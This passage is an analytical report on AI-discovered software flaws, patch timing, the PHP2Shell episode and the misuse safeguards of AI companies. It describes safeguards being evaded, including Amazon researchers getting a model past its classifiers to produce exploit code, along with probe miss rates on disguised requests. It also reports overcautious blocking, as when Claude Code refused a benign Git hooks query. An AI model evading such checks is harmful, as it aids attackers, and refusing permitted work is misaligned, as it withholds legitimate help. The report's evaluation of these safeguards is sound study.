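Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few organizations, but this could only delay the spread of such abilities. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI cited OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a bug-finding system from the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group as signs that other developers were catching up.

The UK's AI Security Institute suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by four to six months, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). By that estimate, an open model comparable to Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and October 2026, but the general lag may not apply to a specialized skill such as writing exploits.

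Many attackers use less advanced models. In Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike describes groups using older open models, whose safeguards are easy to get around. One group attacked a healthcare organization in Argentina by giving an AI agent very basic instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets a visitor send commands to a website's database. Human hackers have used such flaws for decades, so the agent mostly saved the group time.

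### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects users only if no attacker finds it in the meantime. Security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that someone who finds a flaw can no longer assume nobody else has found it, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

AISLE and Anthropic found the same OpenSSL flaw, and Garrity's check of Anthropic's ledger suggests that this was not the only overlap.

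A more alarming case came from PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported two critical flaws in it, later nicknamed PHP2Shell. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and the security company Wiz found the flaws independently. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that both companies, along with the security company Trail of Bits, found them in their own audits, which would be a remarkable overlap. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes OpenAI and Wiz as verifying what Calif had found through an OpenAI programme, which is much easier than discovering the flaws.

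At least one of the PHP flaws had been known since an outside audit in 2024, but PHP's developers could not agree on a fix and knew of no way to exploit it.

All these examples come from people who report what they find. Criminals and spies don't, so it is much harder to measure how often they find the same flaws as defenders. But attackers did already know about one of the SQLite flaws that Google credited to Big Sleep. Such overlap is probably most common in famous projects, which many people are searching at once with similar models. The average overlap among researchers is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any particular flaw.

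### How fast can a patch become an attack?

An attacker who waits for the patch doesn't need to find the flaw independently. Comparing the software before and after a fix shows what the developers changed, and often what was wrong. Making that comparison used to be slow work for specialists. The WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 publicly known flaws.

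*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do by themselves, using 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel. For Firefox, the models could read the source code changes. Microsoft keeps its source code private, so for Windows the models had only the compiled programs, a list of the differences between them and Microsoft's short public descriptions.

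Each model had three attempts at each flaw, without internet access and with Anthropic's misuse safeguards switched off. It first had to use the flaw to cause a crash, then build a working attack. Automatic checks confirmed the results. In the Firefox test, for example, an attack counted only if it worked on the old version and failed on the patched one.

| Model | Firefox crashes | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes | Windows exploits |
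|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 | 18 of 21 | 8 |

Opus 4.6 managed one Firefox exploit. The older Opus 4.5 could crash Firefox through only two of the 18 flaws and exploited none.

Mythos Preview caused its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes and completed its first exploit in just under an hour. All eight Firefox exploits took roughly 12 hours. On Windows, the 18 crashes took up to six hours and cost about $2,200 in usage fees. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

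Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview used 13 of those 14 to cause crashes, and took full control through one rated "unlikely". Organizations that use these ratings to decide which patches can wait may need to reconsider.

Defenders are much slower. For the Firefox flaws, a median of 19 days passed between the fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and the release of a version containing it. During that time, anyone could study the fix before users could install it. Ghostscript's users were in the same position in February. Windows users do better at first because Microsoft normally publishes the patched programs and the update on the same day. But Microsoft's automatic service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of devices, and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

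The study is good evidence that reading a patch no longer takes weeks, but it covers only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits took over the JavaScript engine running alone, without the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that real attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

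The choice of flaws may have helped Claude too. Fifteen of the Firefox flaws came from version 148, in which Mozilla fixed nine JavaScript engine flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, so Claude may have found some of the fifteen itself. And even Mythos Preview exploited at most half of the flaws in each set.

Xiao and colleagues somewhat overstated their results when they concluded that one person with no special expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. The Firefox exploits alone took 12 hours, and experts had prepared the test machines and the automatic checks. But if the update takes 11 days to reach everyone, it hardly matters whether an exploit takes an afternoon or two days.

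### The trouble with a shorter deadline

A shorter deadline gives users the details sooner but leaves maintainers less time to prepare a fix. Releasing a fix early also carries a risk, because the patch gap starts that day. A fix that is released within a week but that users don't install for two months may help attackers more than it helps users.

Invented numbers can illustrate why overlap matters so much. Suppose attackers independently find 10% of flaws within 90 days, at a steady rate. If a flaw is still secret and unfixed on day 30, there is about a 7% chance that an attacker will find it by day 90. Publishing it on day 30 reveals it to every attacker at once. To offset that harm, a 30-day deadline would have to get about 14 other flaws fixed two months sooner for each one it exposed without a fix.

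If attackers find half of all flaws within 90 days, the risk of waiting rises to 37%, and the deadline has to speed up only about two fixes for each flaw it exposes to be worthwhile. The calculation overstates the harm of early publication because it assumes that attackers will use anything published and that users can't protect themselves without a patch. Still, there is good reason to shorten the 90-day deadline if attackers often find the same flaws, and to keep it if they rarely do.

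Anthropic has set a new 30-day deadline for serious flaws, though its patching figures suggest many maintainers will miss it.

The fix in the PHP emergency took 71 days, so under a strict 30-day deadline, the flaws would have become public about six weeks before it was ready. PHP's developers had reason to be careful, because both flaws were in code that nearly every web request uses, and a bad fix could have broken many sites. Anthropic's policy allows extra time for exceptionally complex fixes, and this one would surely have qualified.

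The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, shared the patch early with the companies that distribute PHP, under an embargo in which everyone agreed to release it together. Two days before the release, rumours of the flaws began to spread on social media. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, which kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day, but it still needed time to package the fix.

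Early on 21 October, the software company Chainguard released the fix to its own customers before the foundation released it to everyone. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploits justified this, according to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). Barnes thinks the reports are unconvincing and the early release was wrong. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

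Chainguard's decision would be easier to defend if attackers already had a working exploit. The foundation had been monitoring the code that circulated the evening before and had found none that worked. But OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the firm's honeypots, decoy servers meant to attract attackers, received the first request resembling an attack about 16 hours before the fix came out. The honeypots could record attempts but not show whether they would have succeeded. Because the evidence can be this uncertain, the parties to an embargo need to agree in advance on who can end it and when.

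Another option is to keep the 90 days and shorten the delays that follow. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, which gives attackers less time to study a fix before users can install it. This helps most with open-source software, whose fixes are often public before release. For a program like Windows, releasing patches more often helps less than installing them sooner.

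### What happened in autumn 2026

On the day of the PHP release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution or to install the fix. VirusTotal, a service that analyses malicious files, counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them used versions too old to receive normal updates. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

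By 26 October, nobody had reported the feared mass exploitation, though attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted a wave of website hacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

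Fast patching probably protected many sites, but if Talos was even roughly right, it can't be the whole explanation, because millions of vulnerable systems would have remained for attackers to target. Perhaps the exploit was unreliable on real servers, or other defences blocked it. The episode supports patching quickly when a flaw is this severe and this exposed, but it doesn't show that every unpatched system will soon be attacked.

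A month later, another flaw reopened the same route into PHP, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). Defenders who had rushed to patch in October could not assume they were finished.

Evidence about ordinary attacks is also mixed. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software for testing a company's defences. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attacks were also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, though future tools may be quieter.

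Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found flaws. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible because attacks had increased mostly through weaknesses that defenders already knew about, and apparently not in proportion to the new discoveries.

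On 1 December, the NCSC advised organizations to patch systems connected to the internet "within hours (rather than days)". It was responding to a test by the AI Security Institute, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. The testers had not planted a way in, but no security team was defending the network, and the NCSC cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization. The NCSC expects open models to have comparable abilities during 2027, so its advice is partly preparation for attacks that have not happened yet.

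### The cost of hurrying

Every update can break something, and testing it first takes time. In November, a string of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) noted that the race to patch flaws found by AI can itself cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage.

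The government said there was no sign that the outages were connected, and some involved routine updates or other malfunctions. The outages are therefore weak evidence that AI has made software less reliable, but they are a good reason to consider the risk of failed updates when deciding how fast to patch. If waiting an hour lets an administrator catch a patch that would shut down a hospital's computers, the wait may be worth more than an extra hour of protection.

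This also helps explain why defenders can't simply hand the work to AI. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can often try again after an agent makes a mistake, but a defender whose agent installs a bad update may have caused the outage the update was supposed to prevent.

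The NCSC's earlier advice on the coming "patch wave" tried to balance these risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, the agency recommended automatic updates, including for devices with built-in software, and automatic "hot" patches, which don't need a restart, as long as they don't disrupt services. It advised organizations that can do neither to start with the flaws that put them at most risk. Owners of old equipment that no longer receives patches have to replace it or get it back under support.

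### Is speed the right priority?

Patching is only one layer of defence. Firefox's sandbox would have stopped Opus 4.6's two working exploits, and a company that separates its systems can stop an attacker who hacks one website from reaching the rest. Many intruders don't need a software flaw at all. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argued that stolen passwords and deception are a much bigger problem. The commenter gave no figures, but some evidence is consistent with the claim. When models from several AI companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

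Attackers also ignore most flaws. As of July, they had exploited only 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities, according to an Infosecurity Magazine headline. An organization that treats every patch as an emergency will therefore spend most of its effort on flaws nobody would have used. But it is hard to predict which flaws attackers will use. PHP's developers put off fixing a flaw partly because they knew of no way to exploit it, and two years later Calif had an exploit.

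A more hopeful argument is that if AI is mostly uncovering old mistakes, the supply should eventually run down. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the dry brush. This argument would be more convincing if the number of serious new findings in heavily searched projects were falling. A thousand Linux fixes in one month suggests that many old mistakes remain, and programmers keep adding new code.

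Xiao and colleagues themselves thought reducing the number of bugs would be a more durable solution than patching them faster. They recommended rewriting critical components in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory corruption, and adding protections that block whole types of exploit. These measures would prevent many flaws like the ones Anthropic looked for in February, but not SQL injection or stolen passwords. Rewriting old software takes years, so it doesn't help defenders decide how quickly to install current updates.

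The best evidence for choosing between these priorities would be how long patches had been available before the attacks they could have stopped. If most victims had ignored an update for months, they need to do the basics more reliably, and a target measured in hours would add little. But even careful organizations are too slow if attackers increasingly strike within a day or two of a release. So far, the NCSC's reports fit the first case much better, though the PHP attempts and Anthropic's experiment suggest that the second is already possible. That is reason enough to patch browsers and internet-facing servers much faster now, while still testing updates before installing them on systems that are harder for attackers to reach and would cause serious disruption if they broke.

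## What safeguards against misuse did Anthropic add?

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced six probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity for signs that someone is using it for hacking. The probes were in use from launch, and Anthropic was updating its enforcement procedures to act on what they detected. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "may institute" real-time blocking, which stops a suspicious request before the user gets an answer, and Anthropic added that this could happen "in the near future".

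OpenAI was more restrictive with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released the same day. Nolan reported that OpenAI delayed full API access and reserved some sensitive uses for vetted security professionals.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require the new measures, because it set no formal threshold for hacking ability. In the system card, Anthropic said it added them because the model's skills had improved and the company had already seen misuse. It had disrupted criminals who used AI models for extortion, and a spying campaign it believed was state-sponsored.

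### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers collect many conversations, label each one harmful or harmless, and look for a pattern in the activations that separates the two groups. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's work on such probes. The simplest kind uses this formula:

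```
score = sigmoid(w · h + b)
```

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and then adds b. The sigmoid function turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

A made-up example with three numbers in each list shows the arithmetic, though real lists contain thousands. If h is (2, −1, 3), w is (1, 0.5, 1) and b is −2, the total is 2 − 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 2.5, and the score is about 0.92. A system would flag this text if its threshold were 0.9, but not if it were 0.95. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. The company decides separately whether a flag leads to blocking, a closer automatic check or human review.

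Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has to calculate anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or part of a word). Even a small separate model would need about 8 billion.

Google has published a detailed test of probes for hacking requests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several designs with language models that they had told to judge the same requests. These are some of the error rates for the probe they selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

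| Mistake | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging an ordinary coding request | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagging a harmless security request | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missing a plain attack request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missing a deliberately disguised attack request | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did as well as the language model on plain attacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but much worse on disguised ones. Combining the two worked best, with the probe classifying the clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to the language model.

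Probes can also fail on text unlike their training data. A simple probe that was trained only on short prompts and averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. The selected probe averaged its scores over ten tokens at a time and used the highest average, and it missed 3%.

Google has since used this research to add probes to Gemini. Google's results are only a rough guide to Claude, because its probes checked what users asked, while Anthropic's measure activity as Claude writes its response. Anthropic gave no error rates for its six probes, so outsiders can't tell how accurate they are.

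### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms if malicious requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million requests to Claude are malicious. If the probe catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it flags 90 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of the flagged requests are harmless.

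A closer check can remove most of the false alarms. If it clears 99% of them and keeps 95% of the real attacks flagged, about 100 legitimate requests and 86 attacks remain. Blocking all of them would still stop more legitimate requests than attacks.

Anthropic had already tested a two-step system of this kind for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to a second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic has not said whether its February safeguards against hacking used the same design.

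False alarms do less harm when they lead to review instead of blocking, because a reviewer can look at everything an account has done. At the same invented rates, a legitimate customer who sends 100 requests sets off about one alarm, while an attacker who sends 100 malicious requests sets off about 90. A security researcher is harder to classify because many of their requests resemble attacks.

### Who gets blocked?

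Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, so their requests to Claude may be identical and may produce identical activations. The difference is who is asking and whether they have permission to test the software, and a probe can't reliably detect either from the text.

Carlini and colleagues admitted in February that blocking would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". Such friction can result from a deliberate choice, as in the Google study. When setting their threshold, Kramár and colleagues treated flagging an ordinary request as ten times as bad as missing an attack, and flagging a harmless security request as less than half as bad as missing an attack. This protects most users from false alarms but exposes security professionals to more of them. At the selected probe's error rate of 6.7%, someone who made 50 harmless security requests in a day would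 set off about three alarms.

By early April, Anthropic had begun blocking some requests. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Tim Becker could not resume several sessions in which he was developing exploits. Once the system had flagged something in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, and researchers had to start again.

Later that month, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that automatically blocked prohibited and high-risk hacking requests. During training, it had also experimented with making the model less skilled at hacking. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically. Claude Code refused and directed Helton to the Cyber Verification Program, a new scheme for security professionals.

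### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which was far better than Opus 4.6 at building exploits. In April 2026, Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software.

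The plan was to let these organizations fix their most important systems before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers could benefit first if AI companies released the models carelessly. The independent developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

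A restricted release also keeps the model from many defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to roughly 200. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

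Anthropic also wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other AI company had developed. A week later, it released a model of this class to the public.

### Fable 5 and the June shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone else and had classifiers that checked both requests and answers. Anthropic said it had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

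Anthropic later published the categories that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
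| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

The line between the two kinds of bug-finding makes sense in principle, because blocking a search that any other model can do mostly hurts defenders. But it is hard to apply, because a request to find flaws in CGIF looks the same whether the library contains an obvious mistake or one as subtle as the flaw Claude found there. Anthropic also has to redraw the line whenever a rival releases a better model.

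Anthropic blocked some requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. It called this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged that the company was being deliberately conservative and that this could affect legitimate security work.

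Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig said this was the first known time the US had used export controls of this kind.

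The Trump administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on the company's response to problems with the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

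Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method Amazon had reported in more than 99% of cases. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Johnson called the outcome an agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to GovConWire.

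The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government had shut down both models over something attackers could already do with older ones. Anthropic ran the tests itself but reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It also reported that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

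### Access for verified defenders

Anthropic addresses the dual-use problem mainly by checking who the user is. In February, it offered open-source maintainers free, faster access to Claude Code Security in *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders*. This gave them a scanning tool but did not lift any restrictions on Claude itself.

The Cyber Verification Program, which opened with Opus 4.7, lifts some of these restrictions. The July rules, in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, let professionals apply for free to do high-risk dual-use work, such as developing tools for attack tests. Approval did not unlock prohibited uses such as ransomware. Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days and accepted that it would sometimes turn down people who qualified.

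In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Companies can use Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan their own code, list flaws and suggest fixes, but they can't use the scan to ask for an exploit. Limiting what users can ask for avoids much of the difficulty of judging their requests.

On 6 October, Anthropic expanded the verification programme to include direct use of Mythos models and divided it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current rules:

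| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attack tests, building exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

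Individuals must prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must confirm that they protect their accounts, for example with multi-factor authentication. These rules matter because anyone who took over a verified account would get its permissions. Anthropic also requires most members to let it keep their data so that it can monitor for misuse.

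Red Team Access requires stricter security, background checks and evidence of real security work, such as a recent CVE credit for a testing firm. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, and existing Glasswing members are moving to this tier. Firms need separate approval to use their access for client work.

The tiers are a large improvement for many defenders. In April, only about 50 organizations could use a Mythos model. Now a verified volunteer who maintains a small library can apply with an ordinary paid subscription. But an independent researcher who builds exploits can't apply for Red Team Access without an eligible organization. Anthropic also says reviews for this tier are taking longer than two weeks, and that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked.

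### Do safeguards matter if other models are available?

Josh Bressers, who writes about open-source security, doubted the February safeguards. In *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, he wrote that preventing misuse was "probably impossible", because even if Anthropic could admit only the "good guys", attackers could go to another provider or use an open model. He had tried a new open coding model from Qwen and thought it was "not bad". He also argued that a model doesn't have to be very good to beat people at looking for vulnerabilities, because the work is so hard for people.

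Anthropic's June tests support part of this argument. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 did in the Amazon report and reproduce the exploit demonstration, so blocking only Claude from such work does little to stop attackers.

The objection is weaker for the hardest tasks, such as finding complex flaws and building exploits, where models still differ a great deal. Denying attackers the best model can slow them down or force them to do more of the work themselves, even if they have another model.

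Monitoring is also useful when it doesn't prevent the first attempt. A company that runs its own model can notice a campaign, close the accounts and update its classifiers with what it learns, as Anthropic says it does when it finds new kinds of misuse. Nobody can do this for an open model running on an attacker's machine. Attackers who know about the monitoring may therefore move to open models, which would reduce misuse of Claude but not the total number of attacks. Anthropic has not published enough information to show how often attackers switch or how many attacks its safeguards have prevented.

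Restricting access to Mythos Preview helps to the extent that defenders use the time to fix flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By that estimate, the defenders' head start could begin to run out in December 2026. Glasswing partners have used the time to search and repair their own software, but open-source maintainers have patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them, so the restriction has mostly postponed the danger from the rest.
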